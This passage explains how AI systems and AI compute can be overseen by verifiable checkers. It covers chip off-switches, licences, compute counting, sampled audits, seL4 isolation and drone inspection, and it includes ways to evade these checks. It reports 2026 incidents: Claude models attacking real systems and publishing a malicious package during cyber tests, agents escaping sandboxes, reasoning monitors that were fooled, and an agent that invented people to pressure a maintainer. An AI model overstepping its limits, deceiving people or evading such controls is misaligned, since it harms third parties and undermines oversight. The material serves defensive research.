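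AI systems now fly F-16s in tests, and the first aircraft with a new autonomy kit flew in 2026. A pilot on board can switch between AI and human control, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026). As the backup, the pilot can handle far more situations than a fixed manoeuvre can, but has to notice the danger in time.

### A hierarchy of guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for guarding AI in general with layers of simpler systems. Testing alone provides limited assurance, because a system that has run for n hours without a failure has, with no other information, only about an even chance of lasting another n hours. The target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion hours of flight, and a billion hours is about 115,000 years. If engineers understand a component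 well enough to be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, the same failure-free run supports a prediction about ten times as long. They rarely understand a neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby would rather trust a conventional guard.

Nuclear power stations already use three layers of control. One system runs the plant, a second intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, but the second system makes costly shutdowns rarer. In a self-driving car, the equivalent could be a main AI driver, a separate AI system that handles only safety, and a conventional emergency brake. If the main driver misclassified an obstacle as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the safety system might change lanes before the emergency brake had to act.

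Extra AI layers cannot replace the conventional one. If two AI systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, the chance that both fail on the same demand is one in 100 million only if their failures are independent. But the same unusual scene may cause both to fail, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish independence.

This approach works well when the guard can get the information it needs without AI. To keep a drone inside a permitted area, the guard needs only a conventional navigation system. A car's guard has to detect pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. In the last 5.6 seconds before an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same perception system would have received the same faulty information. Simple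 radar braking avoids this dependence but covers fewer dangers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backup guards, each for a narrow situation such as motorway driving, with a verified detector to choose between them. Designers can also simplify the system's surroundings, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track. These proposals seem sensible, but they restrict what the AI system may do or where. Bloomfield and Rushby are much less hopeful about general-purpose AI, because its dangers depend on how people use it and a guard would need an accurate picture of each situation.

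### Why software often has no brakes

Even in physical systems, stopping is not always safe. An aircraft has to keep flying, and shutting down a reactor can be complex and require expert operators. Engineers have to find a fallback for each machine and prove that the machine can reach it from any state the advanced controller might leave it in.

Some software has a good fallback. For example, a fast, unverified program can sort a copy of a list, and a checker can confirm that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow, verified program sorts the original. Similarly, the old Linux scheduler was a fallback for the AI-written schedulers, and Tether can fall back by discarding a command's changes.

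A car can travel only 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so the monitor can let it continue and check again. Many tasks given to AI agents have no such limit on how much can change between checks. An agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database or publish a secret with one command, so Reach(x, T) includes disasters however short T is, and the switching condition would never let the agent act. A gate has to evaluate each command instead, which may require much more knowledge than measuring a distance.

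Halting an agent can also cause damage. If it stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases, both may be unusable, and if it stops after selling one asset but before buying another, its owner bears the risk until the purchase is made. Emails it has already sent will still have effects, and programs it has started on other machines may keep running. Backups, reversible transactions and small spending limits can make some of these tasks recoverable, but no backup controller can undo the disclosure of a secret that people have already read.

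## Fixed circuits and counters in AI chips

Several researchers have proposed building a checker into the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. The checker would measure how much work a chip does and halt the chip after an agreed amount, without any information about what the work is for. Governments could supervise these chips more easily than programs or data, because few companies make them and people can't copy them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023.

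### An off-switch that works without a signal

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without. For example, a block might send a packet of data to the left if its address begins with 0 and to the right if it begins with 1. The block performs this operation only while it has an allowance, which is a number stored inside it:

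1. When the chip is switched on, the allowance is 0.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
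5. Every operation lowers the allowance by one. At 0 the block stops, and the part of the chip that depends on it stops working too.

The chip halts unless somebody keeps approving its use. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

The nonce prevents owners from using a licence twice. The block rejects a reused licence because it contains an old nonce. The nonces are 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance that a new one matches any earlier one at about one in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after trillions of licences.

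A block enforces a simple safety property: since the chip was last switched on, the block has never performed more operations than its valid licences allowed. It uses a counter, much as the payments gate does to enforce its cap, but this counter goes down. The guarantee holds whatever program the chip runs, as long as nobody forges a signature, steals the secret key, or alters or bypasses the block.

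The blocks are small. Petrie estimates that a compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a whole block comes to less than 40,000 transistors, because the counter and the random number generator add very little. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

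of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against electrical attacks. But even if each block were four times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 2 per cent of the chip.

An attacker who disables one block gains almost nothing, because the many others still halt the chip. This protection only works if every route through the chip passes through some of the blocks. Otherwise a programmer could arrange the work to use only the unguarded routes, so Petrie recommends that auditors check the chip's layout.

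The design has drawbacks besides its transistor count. A faulty block could stop legitimate work. If the authoriser loses its keys, every chip stops for good, and if someone steals them, the thief can license any chip without limit. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. Each round of nonces also sends about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre. Owners of isolated data centres may object because encrypted data looks the same as random numbers, so the nonces could hide a leak.

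### Licences in firmware

The design in *Embedded Off-Switches* requires new chips, but an earlier one, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), works on existing chips. It puts the check into firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Each licence applies to one chip and limits how many clock cycles the chip can run. An example in the paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Licences are numbered, and the firmware accepts only a number higher than any it has accepted before, so it has to store just one number instead of a list of used licences.

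Petrie chose clock cycles because all AI chips can count them. He expected the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, because those had to recognise a particular kind of work. He estimated that a first version would take about three months to develop and that chips could have the system within a year. From its public documentation, the H100 appeared to have the necessary features already. It runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it rejects versions older than a stored minimum.

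The manufacturer can correct a mistake in signed firmware by releasing an update, but an owner who never installs it can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Because firmware can be changed, an attacker who gets a modified version past the signature check removes the limit altogether. Owners could also save up licences and use them after the regulator has stopped issuing new ones. The nonce in the later design makes this harder, because a licence only works for the number the block has just generated.

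### The guarantee processor

Two reports commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency propose a far more capable checker, as part of a system called FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works out the engineering. FlexHEG places a small guarantee processor next to each AI chip, or next to a group of them, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. In the most secure version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip goes through this processor.

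The guarantee processor could count operations and record which chips exchange data. It could sign a certificate stating, for instance, that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size.

Unlike a security block, the guarantee processor can run any program, so it is weaker than the AI chip only in speed and size. It may not be very small, because Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of that chip's power. To make it trustworthy, they rely on a simple, published design that outsiders can compare with samples of the finished product.

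They also discuss how to avoid the limits set by Rice's theorem. A developer could declare a whole computation in advance as a fixed list of mathematical steps, which the guarantee processor could analyse before anything runs. The theorem doesn't apply because the list cannot express loops that depend on the data. But this also excludes mixture-of-experts models, a common type of AI model in which the input determines which parts of the network are used. The alternative is to log and check each step as it happens, as a gate does with actions.

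| Design | What does the checking | What it measures | How people correct it after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Thousands of identical fixed circuits | Uses of each block's operation | They can't |
| Firmware licences | A program on an existing controller | Clock cycles | Update signed by the manufacturer |
| Guarantee processor | A small general-purpose computer | Operations, data and connections | Update signed by several parties |

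### Fixed or updatable logic

A fixed circuit can't be updated, so inspectors don't have to trust whoever would write the updates, but nobody can correct its mistakes. Petrie's off-switch reduces this problem because the decision about who gets a licence stays outside the chip. A regulator can change its policy by issuing fewer licences, without altering any circuit.

The method for checking signatures, however, is part of the circuit. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common algorithm whose security depends on how hard it is to calculate the secret key from the public one. Anyone who found a fast way to do this could forge licences for every chip that uses the same key. Having thousands of identical blocks would not prevent this, because all of them would accept the forgeries.

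Recent news makes such a failure easier to imagine. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, so the statement gives no reason to think that ECDSA in particular is affected, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. A company can make this change in software, but it would have to replace any chip with a hardwired algorithm.

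Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block into each chip. Some would use other algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones, and some would use no cryptography at all. The manufacturer would store 10,000 secret random bits in a non-cryptographic block and give the authoriser a copy. The nonce would select 50 positions, and a valid licence would have to contain the bits stored there. After five years and roughly 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded every licence would know at most half of the secret. That leaves about 25 of the 50 requested bits to guess, or 2<sup>25</sup> combinations, which would take about a year to try at one guess per second.

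No mathematical discovery would speed this up, because the block only compares bits. But an attacker might be able to read the secret out of the block, whereas a block that uses ECDSA contains no secret. A chip with both kinds of block stays locked unless the attacker defeats both.

Engineers could update a guarantee processor to replace a failed algorithm, but the processor uses signatures to check whether an update is genuine. If that signature method fails, an attacker can install an update that removes all the rules. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates, and approval by k out of n parties. For example, if three of five governments had to sign, no two of them could change the rules.

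The original idea for FlexHEG would also have limited what future updates could do, so that even all the parties acting together could not add a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues write that this would require a formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update. The language would have to be general enough to be useful but simple enough for people to work out which rules amount to a backdoor. They consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. Cedar's designers had to strike a similar balance, but questions about file access are much easier to define than a backdoor is.

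Fixed counters with several kinds of signature check seem better for a simple limit on use, since they contain little that anyone would want to update. Rules about how developers train their models will have to change as the technology does, so they need something closer to a guarantee processor.

### What a total can establish

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chip performs

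4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day.

A total of 10<sup>26</sup> operations therefore takes

10<sup>26</sup> / (3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company could reach that total in very different ways:

| Use | Chips | Days | Total operations |
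|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 100,000 | 29 | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1,000 unrelated jobs on 100 chips each | 100,000 | 29 | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Answering users' questions | 10,000 | 290 | 10<sup>26</sup> |

If a regulator licenses all of a company's chips for only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total, the company cannot use them to train a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup>. The regulator can be sure of this without examining any code or data. But a company that rents out 100,000 chips would need licences for 10<sup>26</sup> operations every month to serve its customers. The counters would still give the correct total, but the regulator could not tell from them whether it came from one training run or many small jobs.

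Counting clock cycles makes the limit less precise. The regulator has to assume that the chip does the maximum work in each cycle, so the chip uses up its allowance even while it waits for data. The limit is still sound, but inefficient programs reach it early.

The total may also become a worse indicator of risk. Ansari points out that developers need less computation every year to reach a given level of ability. They can also train a large model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it originally.

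### Following one training run across many chips

To tell one large run from a thousand small jobs, a checker has to follow results from chip to chip. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could do this. At the start, each AI chip is switched off and on to erase old data, and its guarantee processor sets a counter to zero. The processor keeps a log of every chip that could have contributed to the data it holds, with the number of operations each has performed. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the log is sent first. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher operation count.

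The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. With a single running total, B would send back a count of 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

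The procedure needs only comparisons and additions, and a log for a million chips is about 30 megabytes. The procedure counts every operation that could have influenced a result, even if it didn't. If a chip does two unrelated jobs without a restart, the procedure will therefore overstate the size of the second.

Developers could still hide earlier work in data from outside. For example, they could stop a run just below the limit, export the half-trained model and bring it back as "training data" for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or that the system could accept large amounts only after a delay. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a delay of three months, they calculate that reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take at least 30 months. The delay would also slow developers with honest reasons to bring in new data.

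### Recognising training from the outside

Cloud companies already measure the power, memory and network traffic that their customers' jobs use. Ansari reports that machine-learning classifiers trained on such measurements have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten types of model. The users in these tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who try to disguise their work.

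Even if no one disguises their training runs, 95 per cent accuracy may not be enough. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both training runs and other jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs but also about 50 other jobs, so only about one in six flagged jobs will be a training run.

Petrie and Aarne note that a determined user could also keep changing a forbidden job until the classifier accepts it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that a state's jobs would be difficult to classify from power use and similar measurements. Inspectors could make this easier by briefly examining the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples of that state's work.

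Distributed training weakens these signals further, because developers no longer need to keep all their chips in one place. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the groups of chips exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Developers can also divide a run among several cloud companies. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and one analysis suggested that a developer could present this as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. Each company would have a record of a few modest jobs, and none could recognise the whole run unless they shared their records.

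A regulator could make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the large sets of corrections that chips exchange during a big training run. This limit requires no judgement about what the chips are doing. But it is uncertain how long the limit would work, because Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

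### Checking samples of declared work

A company or government can also declare what its chips have done and let others check the declaration. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for two rival states that do not trust each other's hardware:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits where data enters and leaves a group of AI servers. A fixed circuit in the tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
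2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspecting state, which stores them. The owner keeps the traffic and a record of which computation produced it.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner supplies the data behind them to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
4. These computers check that the data matches the hashes, repeat the declared computation and compare the results.
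5. If everything matches, the inspectors learn only that these samples passed.

The hashes commit the owner to one record before anyone knows which parts the inspectors will choose. If the owner later invents a harmless explanation, it must account for exactly the data that the tap recorded.

Repeating the work of a large AI model takes a powerful machine, and such machines are too complex for the inspectors to verify. Cankaya therefore gives the comparison to a much simpler device. This device sends the inputs to the powerful machine but withholds the result that the owner declared, then compares that result with the machine's answer. A compromised machine could not fake a match without obtaining the declared result in some other way. Even with such a simple device, the whole check takes a lot of computation. Unlike checking a proof, repeating a computation can take as much work as doing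 it the first time, so the inspectors can repeat only a sample.

Fortunately, the sample does not have to be large. If a fraction p of the records conceals undeclared work and the inspectors check n records at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.951.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% is undeclared | Chance of detection if 0.1% is undeclared |
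|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so 300 samples work as well for a million records as for a billion. Repeated audits also help. If undeclared work continues at the same rate, it has about a 0.24 per cent chance of escaping two audits of 300 samples each.

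These figures assume that the owner cannot predict or influence which records the inspectors choose, that every check of a false record exposes it, and that the records are similar in size. If a check worked only half the time, 300 samples would have about a 78 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent rate of false records, instead of 95 per cent. If an owner could fit 1 per cent of the computation into 0.01 per cent of the records, a random sample of records would probably miss it.

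Most importantly, the records must cover all the work, because inspectors cannot sample from a secret data centre or a cable that bypasses the tap. Cankaya's system therefore depends on guards, inspections and measures against hidden signals. Even 1 per cent of a large data centre can do a lot of computation. At the rate in the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year.

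Accurate records can also fail the comparison. AI chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. For the output to be exactly reproducible, the owner has to record the type of chip, the model's weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the model processed at once. Cankaya's program uses this information to reproduce the rounding, but it is an early version, demonstrated on a 4-billion-parameter model.

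Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the isolated computers unnecessary. They let an owner prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) on one Nvidia A100 chip. At that speed, 300 proofs would take one chip about 67 hours, which is practical for an audit. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and the problem of reproducing a chip's rounding inside them remains unsolved.

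### What exists and what the law requires

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. Some have more than one rating because a basic version is much easier to build than one that can resist a determined attacker.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records, classification with cooperative users, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
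| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires research and development | Operation counters on chips, off-switches, FlexHEG, cryptographic proofs of training |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, bandwidth limits built into chips |

The mechanisms an international treaty would need most were among the least developed. Ansari cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes. The H100 does have counters for operations and memory use, but Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults. Firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

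FlexHEG had a prototype by 2025, but the prototype only measured a chip's power consumption in fine detail. Cankaya's proposal, which draws on research from June 2026, is still a working draft. Its taps could use ordinary components, but Cankaya knew of no commercial product that hashes traffic in the required way. No one had built a fixed circuit that removes hidden signals from the traffic, although researchers had removed them with a programmable network switch.

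Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to add guarantee processors to new chips and replace the older chips used in leading AI development. Equipment that attaches to existing chips would be quicker to introduce but easier to remove.

The law requires much less than these designs could provide. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has additional duties. The American reporting rule ended in January 2025, when the government revoked the executive order behind it. Britain relies on voluntary testing. Ansari found that all three approaches relied on developers' own figures and that none had set up an independent technical way to check them. American export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but do not themselves provide a way to verify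 where the chips end up or what their owners do with them.

Political objections may delay off-switches as much as engineering problems do. A few countries dominate advanced chip production, and other countries may refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government can stop. Shared control over licences would reduce this concern, but Ansari knew of no detailed design for it.

### Repairing or exploiting a vulnerability

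Even a perfect record of a computation may not show whether its use was acceptable. Petrie and colleagues admit this about FlexHEG, the most capable of these systems, and give the example of a user who searches a computer system for vulnerabilities. A company repairing its software and a criminal planning to break into it might run the same model on the same code and get the same list of flaws. The guarantee processor could record every operation, but the record wouldn't show the difference, which lies in what people do with the list afterwards.

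FlexHEG can therefore enforce a rule against a harmful use only if its computation differs from that of a harmless one. Petrie and colleagues hope researchers will learn to identify more such differences. In the meantime, they suggest combining the chips with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and financial and other intelligence, which can provide evidence about who is using the results and why.

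## What must hold around the checker

Inspections matter for much simpler checkers too, because the actions a gate receives don't show whether other actions bypassed it. Anderson therefore required a reference monitor to check every relevant access, as well as to resist tampering and be small enough to verify. In 2026 several AI systems escaped their test environments because not every relevant access was checked.

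### Every action has to pass through it

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with the outside company that had built the test environment. The earliest incident dates from January, but neither company noticed the open connection until July. One model attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

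Anthropic's first account mostly blamed the set-up, since the instructions had ruled out internet access and the models mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In some runs a model recognised that its target was real and attacked it anyway. The September assessment was harsher, concluding that the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Instructions were also an unreliable barrier. When researchers replayed the package incident and reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent if it had taken three steps since.

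Blocking every outgoing connection at the edge of the test network, except the one to the model itself, would have stopped all four incidents. A firewall can do this by comparing each destination with a one-entry list, so its decision doesn't depend on the model's reasoning about its surroundings. Some more sophisticated checkers lack this protection. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the package incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that the internet was simulated.

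The rule has to cover the whole test network, because the machines the models reached during the exercises were also connected to the internet. It also has to be in force. Both companies intended the tests to run offline, but neither confirmed that they did. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it largely relied on the configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This trial can reveal an open route, but a failed escape doesn't prove that there are none. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's servers, for example, escaped from a closed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

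Some tests need internet access, so the connection cannot be blocked completely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) left it open in one test so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI discovered the activity because data the agent sent through Tor, an anonymity network, set off a general security alert.

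A narrower rule could have let the agents fetch files from listed sites but blocked them from creating accounts or posting anything. That would have prevented the fake identities and the malicious proposal, though a download request can still leak a little data. But if an agent's job is to contribute code to public projects, the gate has to let it post, and somebody has to judge whether the code is malicious.

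### Inspecting only the part that AI must not control

If designers leave few routes to the function that matters, it is easier to confirm that nothing bypasses the checker. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to arms control. Suppose inspectors want to confirm that another country's drone cannot fire without a human decision. The country will not show them all of its software, and they could not interpret the AI parts anyway.

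Mittelsteadt divides the drone into quarantine zones and verification zones. The inspectors never open the quarantine zones, which might include navigation and fuel management, and assume that AI controls them. The weapons system is a verification zone, which the inspectors examine in full. They trace where its commands can come from, and if any can come from a quarantine zone, they cannot certify that a human controls the weapons.

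Leaving out the wire between the zones can separate them. Alternatively, all commands to the weapons system can go through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts them only from authorised sources. It might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but never a command to fire.

The method spares inspectors from analysing the AI, which would be infeasible, but Mittelsteadt expects that many existing systems are too interconnected for it and would need to be redesigned. The method also establishes only where a command came from. If a soldier fires because an AI has wrongly labelled a bus as a tank, the drone still passes the inspection because the command came from a human.

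The owner could also change the software after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt suggests that the inspectors keep a hash of the code they examined, and that a device in the drone could regularly broadcast a new hash for comparison. This works only if the owner cannot interfere with the device. Otherwise, altered software could keep sending the old hash.

### It has to resist tampering

Most checkers run on an operating system, and anyone who takes over its kernel, the part that controls the memory and hardware, can rewrite the checker or switch it off. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that they contain thousands of faults. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. File systems and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

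A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory, a device or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel manages. Suppose an AI agent's software, a gate and a network driver run as three separate programs. The agent holds a capability for a channel to the gate, and only the gate holds one for a channel to the driver. The agent can reach the network only through the gate, and it cannot alter the gate's memory.

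This protection rests on proofs that a computer has checked. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* sets out what they establish, though not every version of the kernel has all of them:

- The kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes, and the machine code matches the C code.
- No program can change data without authorisation.
- No program can interfere with another's access to resources.
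- No program can learn another's information without authorisation.

The first proof, completed in 2009, covered 8,500 lines of C. It was 200,000 lines long and took 11 person-years, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times as much work.

The proofs also depend on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The hardware must work as specified and must not have been tampered with. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof about secrets does not cover leaks through timing. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

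In more than 15 years, nobody has found a case where seL4's verified code departs from its specification, but developers have found defects in every class of unverified code. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical defect that let a program with certain capabilities crash the entire system. It affected even verified versions of the kernel for some Arm processors, because the proofs assume that the processor's cache is managed correctly. For the following release, developers audited more of the code outside the proofs, and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting several of the problems. This record is strong evidence for the proofs, but it also shows attackers that they should look for defects in the unverified code.

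DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, so that seL4 separated the critical software from less trusted parts such as the camera software. Professional attackers with access to one of the less trusted parts failed to break out of it in the six weeks they had. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2018 that rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick also attacked the helicopter during a flight in February 2017. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

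At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to take over a drone protected by seL4, and according to Heiser nobody succeeded. Failed attacks prove little on their own, by Anderson's argument, but these are more informative because they tested a proof's assumptions on real machines.

None of this protects against someone who can open the machine. Researchers have extracted secret keys from secure processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory, and manufacturers such as Intel and AMD exclude these physical attacks from their guarantees. A company guarding against its own AI agent can lock the server room, but licences for AI chips have to be enforceable even against an owner who can physically tamper with the chip.

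### The checker is small, but its trusted base may not be

The payments gate needs one addition and one comparison per transfer, but its guarantee depends on much more:

| What the gate depends on | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Compiler | The running program makes a different comparison from the one people checked |
| Operating system | Another program changes the stored totals |
| Network driver | A transfer goes out that the gate never approved |
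| Clock | The assistant gets a new allowance early |
| Reports from the bank | The gate's totals do not match the money that has moved |
| Configuration | The assistant can reach the bank without going through the gate |

Engineers can shrink some of these parts. The compiler used for seL4 has hundreds of thousands of lines, but a separate tool proves that its output matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Heiser and his colleagues are building an operating system, LionsOS, from small programs that run on seL4. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. When LionsOS has to reuse a Linux driver, it confines the driver to a virtual machine so that a fault cannot spread. A confined driver that carries the gate's payments could still send the wrong one unless the gate signs each payment and the bank checks the signature.

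The configuration needs as much care as the code. seL4 will enforce a configuration even if it mistakenly gives the agent its own channel to the network driver. For some versions of the kernel, developers can write down who may access what, and a verified program sets up the system to match at startup, but what they write down can still be wrong. In a keynote announced in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned that every component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

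Even a perfectly protected gate can be useless if it receives false information. Suppose the payments gate restores part of the allowance when a transfer fails, and that it learns about failures from a tool the assistant can influence. The assistant sends Anna 300 dollars and the transfer succeeds, but the tool reports a failure. The gate resets her total to 0 and allows another 300. Anna has now received 600 dollars, although the gate did every calculation correctly. What people need is

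(the reported events comply) ∧ (the report matches what happened) ⇒ (what happened complies)

and a proof about the gate covers only the first condition.

The gate could get its reports directly from the bank, but the trusted base would then include the bank's system and the connection to it. Or the gate could count every transfer against the allowance when it approves the transfer, and never restore the allowance. It would then need no reports, but it would wrongly block some retries of transfers that had actually failed.

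### Governable AI

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) claim that their design meets all these conditions, even against an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. Every command from the AI goes to a rule enforcement module, which either passes it on or replaces it with a safe one. For example, if the AI tries to turn a car too sharply for its speed, the module reduces the steering angle to the maximum allowed. The rules contain no recursion or randomness, so engineers can analyse them. Officials sign the rules and the module on offline computers, and a security chip in the controller allows only correctly signed software to load.

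Three assumptions carry most of the proof. The AI and the system it controls run on separate devices, the AI cannot attack the hardware physically, and people can write adequate rules. The paper expresses the last of these as follows: there is a set of rules q such that, for every command c and every state s,

rectify(c, q, s) ∈ AcceptableCommand(s)

where rectify is the module's correction of the command. The proof then uses the properties of digital signatures to show that the module and rules in use are the ones people signed. It concludes that every command that reaches the car is acceptable. But the formula already assumes that the signed rules make every command acceptable, so the proof itself establishes only that nobody has replaced them.

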